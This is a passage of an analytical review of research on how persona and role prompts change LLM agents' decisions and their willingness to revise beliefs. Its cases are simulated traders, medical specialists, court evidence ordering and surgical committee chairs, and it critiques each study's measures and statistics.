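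| Wealth differentiation | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Price misalignment | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Loss aversion had a significant effect in every model. The three traits meant to encourage switching significantly increased it in only two of twelve tests, both with p = 0.04. Even if none of those traits had any effect, twelve independent tests would produce two or more significant results at the 0.05 level about 12% of the time.

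The loss-aversion results are much harder to explain by chance. The evidence for them may still be a little weaker than it looks, because the test treats the 32 agents as independent even though they traded the same stocks and saw the same counts of how many agents were using each style. The study also reports no repeated runs.

In the run without traits, agents in one random group outscored those in the other in 134 of 256 pairs, close to an even split. So the scoring method doesn't create a gap between groups whose traits don't differ. But this run compares agents without traits only with each other, so it isn't the no-persona baseline needed to measure the effect of personas.

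### What the loss-aversion score measures

The score uses only the blocks after which the agent kept its style:

score = total fall in returns over those blocks / number of those blocks

A "fall" is the drop from the previous block's return to this one's, and counts as zero if the return rose or stayed level.

This invented example has two agents. For simplicity, both styles earn the same returns, so the agents differ only in their decisions.

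| Block | Return | Fall from previous block | Loyal agent | Restless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | | | |
| 2 | −1% | 3 points | Stays | Stays |
| 3 | −2% | 1 point | Stays | Switches |
| 4 | −2% | 0 | Stays | Switches |
| 5 | −3% | 1 point | Stays | Switches |

The loyal agent never switches, and its score is (3 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. The restless agent stays once and switches three times, and its score is 3 / 1 = 3, more than twice as high.

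The size of an agent's bets also affects its score. If the loyal agent had invested twice as much and made the same decisions to stay or switch, its returns would have doubled, and so would its score, to 2.5. An agent that lost 5% in every block of the year and never switched would be the clearest example of clinging in the simulation, but it would score zero because its returns never fell from one block to the next.

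Bet size is a practical worry here because the traits also appear in the prompt for daily trades. The loss-averse agents read that they tend to hold losing stocks or even buy more, while the comparison agents read that they sell theirs. The two groups probably ended up with different portfolios, whose returns would have fluctuated by different amounts, and this could account for some of the gap in scores. The published figures don't show how much, or even in which direction it would push the scores.

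The score also doesn't account for how the other style performed. If both styles lost money because the whole market fell, staying was not a mistake. The researchers had the data to correct for this, because their software recorded what each agent would have earned with the other style.

### The scores for switching have a similar flaw

The wealth-differentiation score is the other style's average lead when the agent switches. An agent that cares a lot about falling behind should switch as soon as the other style gets slightly ahead, which lowers its score. Suppose a sensitive agent switches when the other style is ahead by 1, 2, 3 and 6 points, and an insensitive one switches only at 6. The sensitive agent scores 3 and the insensitive one scores 6.

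The herding score works the same way, but uses the share of agents on the other style instead of that style's lead. An agent that is eager to follow others lowers its own average when it joins a majority of 55%. The price-misalignment score has a different problem, because it depends partly on how the stock moved over the following 20 days, which no agent could have known when it decided.

The mostly insignificant results for these traits don't rule out that the personas made agents switch methods earlier and more often, because the scores may not reflect such a change.

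The researchers tested their scores on simple traders that followed programmed rules instead of using a language model. All four traits had significant effects, with p-values from 0.0003 to 0.016. This is good evidence that the scores can detect a trait that is programmed in. However, a language model may express the same trait differently, and none of the scores measures how often agents switch.

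### Two opposite personas

The published text for the weak form of loss aversion advises against clinging to losing positions, although the study describes the weak form of each trait as neutral. It tells the agent to "cut losers decisively when evidence indicates a mistake" and to treat sunk costs as irrelevant. The strong version tells the agent that after losses it will "postpone major switches and decisions".

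The gap between them could therefore exist because the loss-averse persona made agents stay through larger falls than they otherwise would, or because the comparison persona made them more willing to leave. The run without traits could have settled this, at least for GPT-4o-mini, if the researchers had reported its average score with those of the other two groups.

It is also unclear whether the agents were expressing a character or obeying an instruction. In economics, loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. That alone doesn't imply that a trader will keep a failing method, and it might equally make the trader get out early. In the trading tests by Wang and colleagues, a loss-averse persona did not significantly increase holding after losses.

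The goal in the switching prompt is maximum profit, but the loss-averse text adds a second aim by describing a trader who prefers to avoid short-term pain even if long-run results are worse. An agent that stays with a losing style might be misjudging the evidence, or it might be putting the character's comfort ahead of profit.

The published switching prompt only labels the agent as "aligned" or "not aligned" with each trait, such as loss aversion. The longer descriptions appear in the daily trading prompt, and each agent's memory stores its traits, so the agent may also have seen the descriptions during the reviews. Running the experiment with the label alone would show how much of the effect depends on the instruction to postpone.

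### What switching rates would add

The study gives no switching rates for any group. To judge whether the loss-averse persona made agents cling to a failing style, we would need to know how often agents kept their style when the other style was ahead and how often they kept it when the other style was behind. We would need both rates for agents with the loss-averse persona, with the opposite persona and with no trait text.

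With those figures, we could calculate a difference in differences and identify any agent that never switched. There should be plenty of data, since a year contains about 25 reviews, or roughly 400 decisions for each group of 16 agents.

The only evidence of switching comes from a case study dated 6 August 2024. The simulation had started with 16 agents using the technical style and 16 using the fundamental one. By that date, 25 were using the technical style and 7 the fundamental one, so at least nine agents had switched. Each of the 32 agents had faced about fourteen reviews by then, which means they switched in at least nine of about 450 decisions, or 2%. The true number could be far higher, because an agent that switches and later switches back leaves the totals unchanged.

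The agent in the case study had strong forms of herding and wealth differentiation, and it switched to the technical style. Its explanation mentioned that this style had earned more and that many agents were following it. These reasons fit its persona, but a profit-maximizing agent with no persona could have given them too, since both facts were in the prompt.

### Selling winners and holding losers without a persona

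Traders can cling to a single stock as well as to a method, as in the disposition effect that Ouyang and Sui found in their simulated markets. They gave every agent the same role, a "rational, profit-maximizing participant" in the market. If that role had any influence, it should have reduced the effect.

A trader may sell a winner simply because they expect the price to drop. In every period, each agent therefore forecast the current price and the price 2, 5 and 10 periods ahead, with a bonus for each forecast that came close. The analysis could then control for agents' average forecasts when testing whether they were more likely to sell at a gain.

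The table shows how many percentage points more likely an agent was to be a net seller when the price was above what it had paid.

| Analysis | Without forecasts | Allowing for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts for differences between agents | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Also adjusts for differences between rounds and simulations | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Allowing for forecasts removes about two thirds of the effect in the first analysis but only about 15% in the second. Part of the effect remains in both, so the agents' stated beliefs about future prices don't fully explain the selling. But the remaining effect is small, between two and three percentage points.

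It may also be partly sensible, since a "gain" at first meant only that the price was above the shares' true value of 14. Selling never changed an agent's recorded purchase price, and buying changed it only gradually. If an agent with its original four shares bought two more at 20, its recorded purchase price would be (4 × 14 + 2 × 20) / 6 = 16. The forecasts correct for this only if agents who saw that the shares were overpriced also predicted that the price would fall.

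When Ouyang and Sui used a prompt to encourage loss aversion, the average market price fell from about 17 to about 14, back to the true value. They don't report whether the prompt also made agents hold losing shares for longer, the result that would matter most here.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, measured both loss aversion and the disposition effect under different personas. Four models made investment choices as a rational investor or as one of five biased ones. The loss-averse profile described an investor who wants to protect capital and finds losses especially painful, and the researchers tried not to prescribe specific behaviour. In gambles with even odds, the models weighed losses 1.12 times as heavily as gains with the rational profile and 3.00 times with the loss-averse one. At 3.00, an agent would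 risk losing $100 only if it could win about $300.

The disposition effect changed much less. Yee and Koh's measure rose from 0.06 with the rational profile to 0.21 with a biased one, compared with 1.60 for people. These numbers are hard to interpret because the model and human figures may use different scales. The human figure is the share of winning investments sold divided by the share of losing ones sold, so an unbiased investor would score 1. On that scale, 0.21 would mean that the models sold losers almost five times as readily as winners, whereas people sell winners more readily. But Yee and Koh describe 0.06 as almost no effect, which makes sense only if an unbiased investor scores 0. The measure was also unstable when they split the data in half.

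On either reading, a persona that made Yee and Koh's models far more averse to losses in gambles didn't make them hold on to losing shares the way people do. The persistence in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* therefore more likely came from the explicit advice to postpone, although Yee and Koh's agents made isolated choices that had no later consequences for them.

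## Medical specialists and courtroom advocates facing contrary evidence

A trader can see from the price whether a bet has lost, but doctors and courts must first decide what a test result or a witness's statement is evidence of, and a professional role could affect that judgement. In a simulated medical case from November 2025, most of the AI specialists became more willing to accept a disputed diagnosis after reading a bulletin about it, but the neurologist reportedly did not. This could be clinging, but the neurologist's prompt may have asked for scepticism, and a reasonable doctor might have given the bulletin little weight.

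### One child and four specialists

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional case of a seven-year-old girl who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and separation anxiety after an infection. Her symptoms fit PANDAS, a proposed condition in which a strep infection leads to an autoimmune reaction with psychiatric symptoms. Doctors have argued for decades about whether infections cause such cases.

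GPT-4o played the doctors and the parent. At each visit, a doctor reads the shared medical record, talks with the parent and adds a note. A lab agent holds the test results and releases each one only when a doctor orders that test. Between visits, the software can privately query a doctor about whether an infection triggered the illness. The answer stays out of the record, so it can't influence the other doctors.

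| Specialist | Starting view | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | Sceptical, because infections are too common to show a cause | Further visits, but not the bulletin |
| Rheumatologist | Plausible, because similar illnesses follow other infections | The bulletin, further visits, and which specialists came earlier |
| Psychiatrist | Sudden OCD of unknown cause, which needs standard treatment | The bulletin and further visits |
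| Paediatrician | Sceptical, and inclined to refer the child to a specialist | The bulletin and further visits, especially the rheumatologist's |

These agents were given more than a job title. The paediatrician's prompt describes a doctor who is cautious about overdiagnosis and follows the American Academy of Pediatrics. It also summarises a 2008 study of strep and childhood tics and adds that the study "reinforces your caution". The paper doesn't print the neurologist's prompt, but it gives "skeptical neurologist" as an example of what a persona file defines. The neurologist's doubts may therefore come from the prompt rather than from what GPT-4o associates with neurology. Moore and colleagues didn't run the case without a persona, so it is unknown how GPT-4o would have assessed it without one.

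### The bulletin

Every agent received the bulletin, which stated that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised the syndrome as a research focus. Without the bulletin, the paediatrician was still sceptical at the tenth visit and neutral by the fifteenth, whereas with it the paediatrician was neutral by the third visit and believed in an infectious cause by the fifteenth. Moore and colleagues report that every specialist except the neurologist shifted. A later version of the paper, *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026), marks the neurologist's result as "not shown".

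The paediatrician's shift is partly due to its prompt, which tells it to follow the organisation named in the bulletin. The neurologist may have had no such instruction. A research focus is also weak evidence, because organisations support research into open questions. Elsewhere in the paper, the inserted article states that infections can trigger these symptoms, which is a much stronger claim. How far a sensible neurologist should have changed its view depends on which version the agents read.

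In a separate experiment on the order of visits, all the specialists, including the neurologist, gave an infectious cause a higher score at the end than at the start.

The neurologist's use of the 2008 study is better evidence of a fault. The agent kept citing the study as a refutation of the infection hypothesis, which it is not. The agents often treated a failure to find a link as proof that no link exists. That reasoning is wrong whatever the child's diagnosis, and a reminder in the shared prompt made it less common. All the agents also assumed that the child must have strep now, although some illnesses appear after the infection has gone. Since every role assumed this, specialty alone is unlikely to explain it.

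### Early notes and the order of visits

After one visit, the paediatrician's note gave diagnosis codes for OCD and separation anxiety, recorded a negative rapid strep test and recommended seeing a psychiatrist. The next doctor began with two psychiatric diagnoses already in the record. Moore and colleagues found that early notes strongly influenced later reasoning even when later evidence contradicted them, and that hiding the notes reduced this effect, though they don't say by how much.

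This anchoring may differ from the self-consistency that Kumaran and colleagues measured, which applied only to a model's own earlier answers. The notes here came from several doctors, so the anchoring could partly reflect deference to a colleague.

To study the effect of visit order, the researchers arranged the neurologist, psychiatrist and rheumatologist in all six possible sequences, with paediatrician visits in between, and ran each sequence three times. They scored belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10. The paediatrician's score rose as visits accumulated, but only the rheumatologist's visits produced a significant increase. The rheumatologist scored higher when the child had seen the neurologist first and then the psychiatrist than when the psychiatrist came first.

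The order of visits also changed the evidence. Test results appear only after someone orders the test, so a rheumatologist who comes early may put useful results in the record sooner. The paediatrician could then be responding to those results rather than to the rheumatologist's opinion.

According to Moore and colleagues, beliefs changed most reliably when someone pointed out a contradiction or a prompt required the agent to resolve one. This fits the gains from explicit belief checks in household agents, but Moore and colleagues give no success rates. In the one long exchange they print, the parent asks why nobody will test for strep even though the girl had a sore throat weeks earlier. The paediatrician cites guidelines and softens only slightly. The parent was also arguing for the disputed diagnosis, so an agent that gave way might have been sycophantic. A fairer test would include a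 parent who argues against the diagnosis and another whose objections are groundless.

### How the question changed the answer

The paediatrician seemed to hold different beliefs depending on how the researchers asked. These are its answers at five of the visits, without the bulletin:

| Visit | Choose a stance on infection | Name the likeliest diagnosis | List diagnoses, then choose a stance |
|---|---|---|---|
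| 1 | Sceptical | Viral throat infection | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | PANDAS | Believes |

Moore and colleagues call the middle column "Sherlock mode" and suggest that the word "diagnoses" in the prompt led the model to drop its cautious persona. But the prompt for the last column also asked for diagnoses, and the agent remained sceptical until at least the tenth visit.

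The answers may not conflict. PANS is a broader category than PANDAS and doesn't require an infection. The most likely of ten diagnoses can also be improbable. If the agent gives PANDAS a 30% chance and no other diagnosis more than 10%, it should name PANDAS and still be sceptical. Asking the agent for the probability of each diagnosis would show whether the persona kept it from stating a belief or the two questions had different answers.

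### Knowledge, starting belief or weight on evidence

A prompt that assigns a medical specialty might make an agent resist a diagnosis by giving it relevant knowledge, by giving it a low initial belief in that diagnosis, or by making it give too little weight to evidence. Only the last of these is clinging.

A specialist's knowledge can justify resisting contrary evidence. Suppose 60% of children whose psychiatric symptoms were not caused by an infection have still had one recently. Learning that a child had a recent infection can then multiply the odds of an infectious cause by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A neurologist who knows this should give little weight to a recent sore throat.

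A low starting belief can look like underweighting. Here are three invented doctors who receive two pieces of evidence, each of which should multiply the odds by 4:

| Doctor | At the start | After one piece | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologist, full weight | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Neurologist, full weight | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| Neurologist, half weight | 10% | 18% | 31% |

If "sceptical" covers anything below 40%, both neurologists are still labelled sceptical after the first piece of evidence, even though one has updated perfectly. Labels as coarse as those in the simulation can't distinguish between them. The simulation also used a single invented case with no agreed answer, so the neurologist's final doubts alone can't be counted as an error.

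Other medical evidence suggests that a role can change a model's starting tendency. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical models with no persona and with one-sentence descriptions of roles such as emergency physician. The models had to choose between self-care, routine care and emergency care. The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases.

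Extra knowledge should not have made the models worse at routine cases, but a stronger tendency to treat patients as emergencies would explain both results. The temperament labels did not reliably predict behavior, since the "cautious" physician sent more patients to emergency care than the "bold" one in some models and fewer in others. These were single decisions, so they don't show how a role affects the weight a model gives to later evidence.

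In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues propose a system that stores the arguments an agent has met and updates its stance by a rule with an explicit, adjustable setting for how much weight evidence gets. A developer could then, in principle, give a neurologist a low starting belief without also making it discount evidence.

### The same trial in two orders

The effect of order is easier to isolate in a court case, because an experimenter can rearrange the evidence without changing it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each transcript into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each one supported guilt. Another model, playing the court, started from even odds and received the evidence in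 three batches. After each batch, it stated its belief and chose to convict or acquit.

The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in the "prosecution" condition and last in the "defence" condition. The names describe only this order, and no model played a lawyer, so the experiment doesn't show how advocates would revise their views.

Suppose the three batches should multiply the odds of guilt by 4, 2 and ½. A court that follows Bayes' rule would believe the following:

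| After batch | Prosecution order | Defence order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 89% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |

The early gap and the fall at the end of the prosecution order are both correct. Only a gap after the last batch would be an error. Cheng and colleagues report more convictions with the prosecution order in every model, even when the prompt required Bayesian updating, and infer that the models favour early evidence. But their discussion doesn't separate the final gap from the earlier ones. It also cites a sharp fall in convictions when weak evidence followed strong, although a court that clung to its first impression would change its verdict too little.

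For trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers calculated the belief that Bayes' rule would give and compared it with each model's stated belief. Large models matched it moderately well, while smaller ones matched it less well and were more erratic. Some of the mismatch could come from disagreement about the evidence rather than poor updating. When crowdworkers reviewed Gemini's annotations for 435 pieces of evidence, they adjusted 229.

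The first batch shows the difference in size more concretely. With instructions to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 21.9% of cases in the defence order and 87.0% in the prosecution order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 31.2% and 46.9%. The smaller gap isn't a sign of fairness. The two orders had shown the court different evidence by then, and Llama responded to the difference much less. (GPT-5 judged only a subset of the cases, so the comparison is approximate.)

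### Telling a court to underreact

Cheng and colleagues also gave the models equations for updating badly. One rule keeps the court halfway between its starting belief and the Bayesian answer:

new belief = 0.5 × starting belief + 0.5 × Bayesian belief

GPT-5's conviction rate after the first batch of the prosecution order fell from 87.0% to 26.1%. This does not by itself show that a large model can underweight evidence on request, because the prompt also told the court that its starting belief leaned towards innocence. From even odds, the equation would turn a Bayesian belief of 80% into 65%, which still makes guilt more likely than not. The fall must therefore come from the lean towards innocence, from a court that requires more than "more likely than not" to convict, or from a loose reading of the equation.

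Larger models weren't always better at following such rules. Under the same instruction, GPT-OSS-120B convicted slightly more often in the prosecution order, at 97.5% instead of 93.5%. Training three small models on several updating rules reduced their average error by 26.5% on versions of the rules with unfamiliar settings. But training them on only one family of rules made all three worse at imitating motivated reasoning.

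The researchers then compared equations with personas described in words, such as a judge who is "anchored to your starting position". The equations matched real verdicts better than the described personas did in five of seven models, by 4.7 to 9.1 points, and slightly worse in the two Llama models. But the equations had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted their settings to verdicts from the same court sessions.

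### Advocates and jurors

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 Swiss Supreme Court rulings as a judge, as an advocate or with no role. Another model compared o1's summaries with an expert's and scored them for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out. The summaries o1 wrote as a judge averaged about 6.5. Its summaries as a prosecutor averaged 0.15 points higher than that, and its summaries as a defence lawyer 0.48 points higher.

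The prompts account for some of this difference. The defence lawyer is instructed to give arguments that help the client and to rebut the other side, while the prosecutor is required to attend to evidence in both directions. A lawyer can also write a one-sided summary without believing it. But if an agent later relies on its own one-sided summary instead of the full ruling, it may never see the evidence that should change its mind.

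Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, studied jurors, who unlike advocates have no client to defend. Wu gave 20 models juror profiles with political leanings and compared their verdicts on invented cases with and without a statement from the defendant. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model, and in 15 of the 20 models the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Wu likens the unchanged verdicts to human jurors who make up their minds early. But Wu compared verdicts on two versions of a case, not a juror's opinion before and after hearing the defendant. A juror who reached the same verdict on both versions may simply have found the statement unconvincing.

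## A committee chair described by rules or by traits

Most of the prompts in the earlier experiments mixed character with instructions, so it was hard to tell which had changed the agents' decisions. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) separated the two by writing three kinds of leader twice, once as rules of conduct and once as personality traits, and having each one chair the same medical meetings. In both versions, the autocratic chair was quicker to operate and the avoidant chair slower. But only the rule-based autocratic chair ignored more warnings and dropped its fallback plans.

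### One department, twenty patients

The patients had degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn bones and discs in the neck press on the spinal cord. For mild cases, guidelines accept either surgery or supervised rehabilitation, so a department often has a real choice. Bai and colleagues took 20 published cases and had a model delete the treatment decision and everything after it. Seven agents then discussed each patient:

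1. A resident and a radiologist report the case.
2. A neurologist lists the red flags, or findings that might change the diagnosis or the plan. An anaesthetist assesses the risks, and a rehabilitation physician argues for treatment without surgery.
3. The chair's deputy proposes options and raises objections, and the rehabilitation physician replies.
4. The chair operates now, orders more tests first, chooses treatment without surgery, or postpones. If it hasn't decided, steps 3 and 4 run once more.

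The software generated the statements in the first two steps once per case and replayed them word for word in all 360 runs. Only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed. Any difference between two chairs on the same patient must therefore come from those prompts or from randomness in the model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro. The simulated specialists who assessed the child with sudden OCD had no such fixed record.

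The baseline chair's only instruction was to run the meeting "as you see fit". It kept the job title of department director but had no assigned leadership style. The table shows how often each chair chose to operate now.

| Chair | Described by rules | Described by traits |
|---|---|---|
| No leadership persona | 57% | (same runs) |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

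With rules, the autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate surgery in 13 of the 20 cases and lowered it in none. The avoidant persona lowered it in 17 and raised it in none. The consultative persona had no clear effect. On a subset of ten cases, the autocratic and avoidant effects kept their direction when Bai and colleagues reworded the rules and when they ran the chair and deputy on a different model, gpt-5.6-terra.

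### A lower bar for operating

The personas mostly affected the timing of surgery. The autocratic and baseline chairs kept surgery as the plan in every ruling. The avoidant chair kept it in 88% of rulings, but ordered more tests first in 95% of runs.

The autocratic chair still took some account of the patients. It hesitated on only three cases, and the baseline chair had never chosen immediate surgery in any of them. The avoidant chair chose to operate only once, on a patient the baseline chair had operated on every time. The personas seem to have changed how much evidence the chair needed before acting, while leaving its ranking of the patients largely intact. The avoidant persona also changed the chair's medical judgement. The chair considered surgery indicated in 53% of rulings with this persona, compared with 93% without a persona.

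The rules explain some of the 93%. They require the autocratic chair to reject objections briskly, and they include an example rejection, that "the compression is unambiguous" and that treatment without surgery would waste time. The chair can reuse this argument to justify operating on any patient.

The deputy's prompt changed too. When the chair was autocratic, the deputy had to offer a single option and soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 to 1.0 per run. The autocratic chair therefore heard less opposition and was also instructed to dismiss it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they report come from the two prompts together, and that isolating the chair's share would require a test with the deputy held constant.

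The chair didn't follow every rule. The avoidant chair had an instruction to prefer the option without surgery, but it chose that option in only 2 of 60 runs. Instead, it avoided operating by continuing to test.

### The same leaders without the rules

The trait versions contain no words about treatment, tests, the family or the running of the meeting. The autocratic chair's self-esteem depends on being right, it trusts its experience over the literature, and it has a strong need for closure. The avoidant chair is anxious and thinks first about who will get the blame. To see how much of each effect survived, Bai and colleagues compared the two versions:

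share kept = (rate with traits − baseline rate) / (rate with rules − baseline rate)

For the autocratic chair, the effect is 20.8 points with traits, or 57% of the 36.7 points with rules. For the avoidant chair, it is 41.7 points with traits, or 76% of the 55 points with rules. These percentages are rough because each effect is uncertain. The autocratic effect could plausibly be from 23 to 50 points with rules and from 11 to 32 with traits.

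A description of character can therefore change a decision without naming it. But the trait text still contains some guidance. The autocratic chair's description includes the phrase "you are inclined to stop weighing further evidence", which applies once the chair has formed a view. This resembles the line in THEATRON's overconfidence prompt about reading unclear signals as confirmation. The heading above the traits says they are not instructions, but a model could still treat a description of how it decides as guidance on how to decide.

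The two versions differed much more in their other effects:

| Chair and behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autocratic: red flags not addressed | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
| Autocratic: plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: orders tests before deciding on surgery | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
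| Avoidant: involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

The rules directly required two of these behaviours, the missing fallback and the appeal to the family, and both disappeared or nearly disappeared when the rules were removed. The trait description still produced haste, delay and extra testing.

Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may be the reason. Ignoring a warning or handing a hard decision to the family breaks a norm of good medical practice, and a model trained to behave well may not do either unless a prompt explicitly tells it to. They propose repeating the test on less aligned models. The lack of explicit action words is a weaker explanation for the avoidant chair, which ordered more tests and rarely involved the family even though its traits mention neither.

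### Seizing and freezing

The need for closure in the autocratic chair's description comes from psychology. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) defines it as a desire for definite knowledge on an issue and derives two tendencies from it. Seizing is the urge to reach a conclusion as soon as possible, and freezing is the urge to keep it for as long as possible.

Only freezing resembles clinging, because it starts once the agent has a working thesis. Seizing happens earlier, before the agent has a plan to cling to. A chair that operates after a brief look at the evidence may be hasty, but it might still abandon the operation at the first sign of trouble.

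The traits reproduced seizing. Bai and colleagues conclude that the traits did not reproduce freezing, but they measured it by unaddressed red flags and missing fallback plans, neither of which captures freezing well. Their conclusion is therefore little reassurance for developers who give agents a decisive temperament.

Freezing concerns how an agent treats evidence that arrives after it has formed a view. Here the red flags were in the record before the chair did so, and no evidence arrived later. The prompt for the autocratic chair with rules includes "you do not change your conclusion", but no run tested that rule because the chair gave its ruling in the first round every time.

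The rise from 50.0% to 71.8% could be partly due to how short the rulings are. The rules call for a short, clear plan, and the model that coded the red flags, also deepseek-v4-pro, judged the chair only by its written rulings. A chair that writes less will leave more findings unmentioned, whether or not it considered them.

The result is also less clear for the most important warnings. In nine cases, the neurologist had marked some flags as changing the plan or the grounds for surgery, and the software gave these to the chair to answer. Compared with the baseline, the autocratic chair left 7 percentage points more of these flags unaddressed when described by rules and 15 percentage points more when described by traits. Neither difference is statistically reliable, and only three cases changed in the trait version. The traits might have made the chair disregard the findings that mattered most,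 but the experiment was too small to tell.

### The operation whose result the chair never saw

The simulation ends when the chair rules, without showing whether the patient recovered, so the study contains no failing strategy. One of the 20 cases shows how a longer simulation could include one.

The patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking had worsened for two years. He had pressure on the spinal cord in his neck and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can also make walking harder. Without a persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair described by rules chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus.

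This was not obviously a mistake, since the patient's real doctors also began with that operation and the neurologist had marked the hydrocephalus as only coexisting with the surgical decision. But the man's walking kept getting worse over the next year, a repeat test for hydrocephalus was positive, and surgeons put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

An experimenter could show the chair those later findings and ask it to decide again. A chair that clings would blame the neck and propose more surgery there, while one that updates would turn to the hydrocephalus. The experimenter would need to tell every chair that it had chosen the same recorded operation, and would have to change the details of the published case in case the model remembered the outcome.

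### More agreement between runs, but no more than chance

The autocratic and avoidant personas made the department look more reliable. Without a persona, all three runs gave the same ruling in only 50% of cases. When rules described the persona, the figure rose to 85% for the autocratic chair and 90% for the avoidant one. Some clinical systems use such agreement as a sign that their answers are dependable.

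But a chair that almost always gives the same ruling will agree with itself whatever the patient's condition. If each run drew its ruling at random, using the chair's overall shares, the chance that three runs would match is the sum of the cubed shares:

autocratic: 0.933³ + 0.067³ ≈ 0.81

no persona: 0.567³ + 0.417³ + 0.017³ ≈ 0.25

The autocratic chair's 85% is only about 4 points above chance, whereas the baseline chair's 50% is 25 points above it.

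Fleiss' kappa, a standard correction for chance, gives a similar result using pairs of runs. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the baseline chair, 65% of pairs agreed and 49.5% were expected to agree by chance, so kappa is 15.5/50.5, or 0.31. For the autocratic chair, 90% agreed and 87.6% were expected to by chance, so kappa is about 0.20. Both values are very uncertain, so the drop may not be real, but there is no sign of an increase.

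A persona can therefore replace scattered decisions with a consistent bias, so steady behaviour across repeated runs is poor evidence that an agent acting over many steps has sound judgement. For example, Gemini's overconfident trader bought Tesla stock every day in all five runs.

### When a role changes only the language

A job title alone seems to have less effect than either rules or traits. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) presented 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases to GPT-5 and asked it to answer as a surgical, medical or radiation oncologist. Between 94% and 99% of the answers contained language typical of the specialty. But the recommended treatment was the same across the three roles in 72 cases, and the answers matched a real tumour board's decisions at similar rates (84%, 84% and 78%).

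The comparison had little power to detect modest differences, so it doesn't show that the roles had no effect. Its result also fits the spine results better than it first appears to, because Stifini and colleagues looked at which treatment the model recommended, and the spine chairs also nearly always planned the same treatment. A test that recorded only whether the chairs planned surgery would have missed most of the personas' effects.

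In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that trait descriptions change how models describe themselves more reliably than how they act. Given an agreeable persona, 12 models rated themselves as much more agreeable on a questionnaire, but their tendency to give in to a user's opinion on moral dilemmas changed little and inconsistently. A persona high in self-control had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

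Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for the same gap inside four small open-weight models. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They applied the same pattern while the model filled in a questionnaire and while it chose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump a balloon. Patterns built from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the choices in none of 40.

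Patterns built from task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", changed the choices in 11 of 16 tests. When the researchers removed the components linked to surface cues, only 32% of that effect remained. Most of the drop came from removing quantity cues, so an instruction to flip as many cards as possible may work largely by making the model favour large numbers. Instructions changed behaviour where traits did not, but perhaps without making the model more risk-seeking in general.

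Traits may have altered the spine chair's decisions because they described a way of deciding, such as a need for closure or a fear of blame, whereas a love of thrills gives little guidance on how many cards to turn over. Another possible explanation is that the chair reasoned at length before ruling, while Kocielnik and colleagues read each choice directly from the model's answer probabilities. The models also differed, so either explanation could be wrong.

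A questionnaire is a poor way to check whether a persona has made an agent stubborn. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used questions designed around the ways models differ. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

### The story around the task

All 20 spine cases involved the same kind of decision in the same setting, so they don't show whether the autocratic chair would be equally hasty in a loan committee. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested whether personas keep their effects when the setting changes. They built three investigation games that differ only in their story, which is about a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a theft in a mansion. In each game, the agent works through four stages by reading documents,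 talking to characters, running tests and moving between places.

Three models played every game with each of ten personas, for a total of 1,890 sessions. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the crime story. In two of the three stories, the favoured action tended to accompany lower success in most models, so the agents weren't simply adapting well to each setting.

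This comparison probably understates the influence of personas, if an assigned occupation counts as one. The agent was a student in the first story, an engineer in the second and a detective in the third, so part of what Wang and colleagues count as the story's effect could be the effect of the occupation. Within a single story, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

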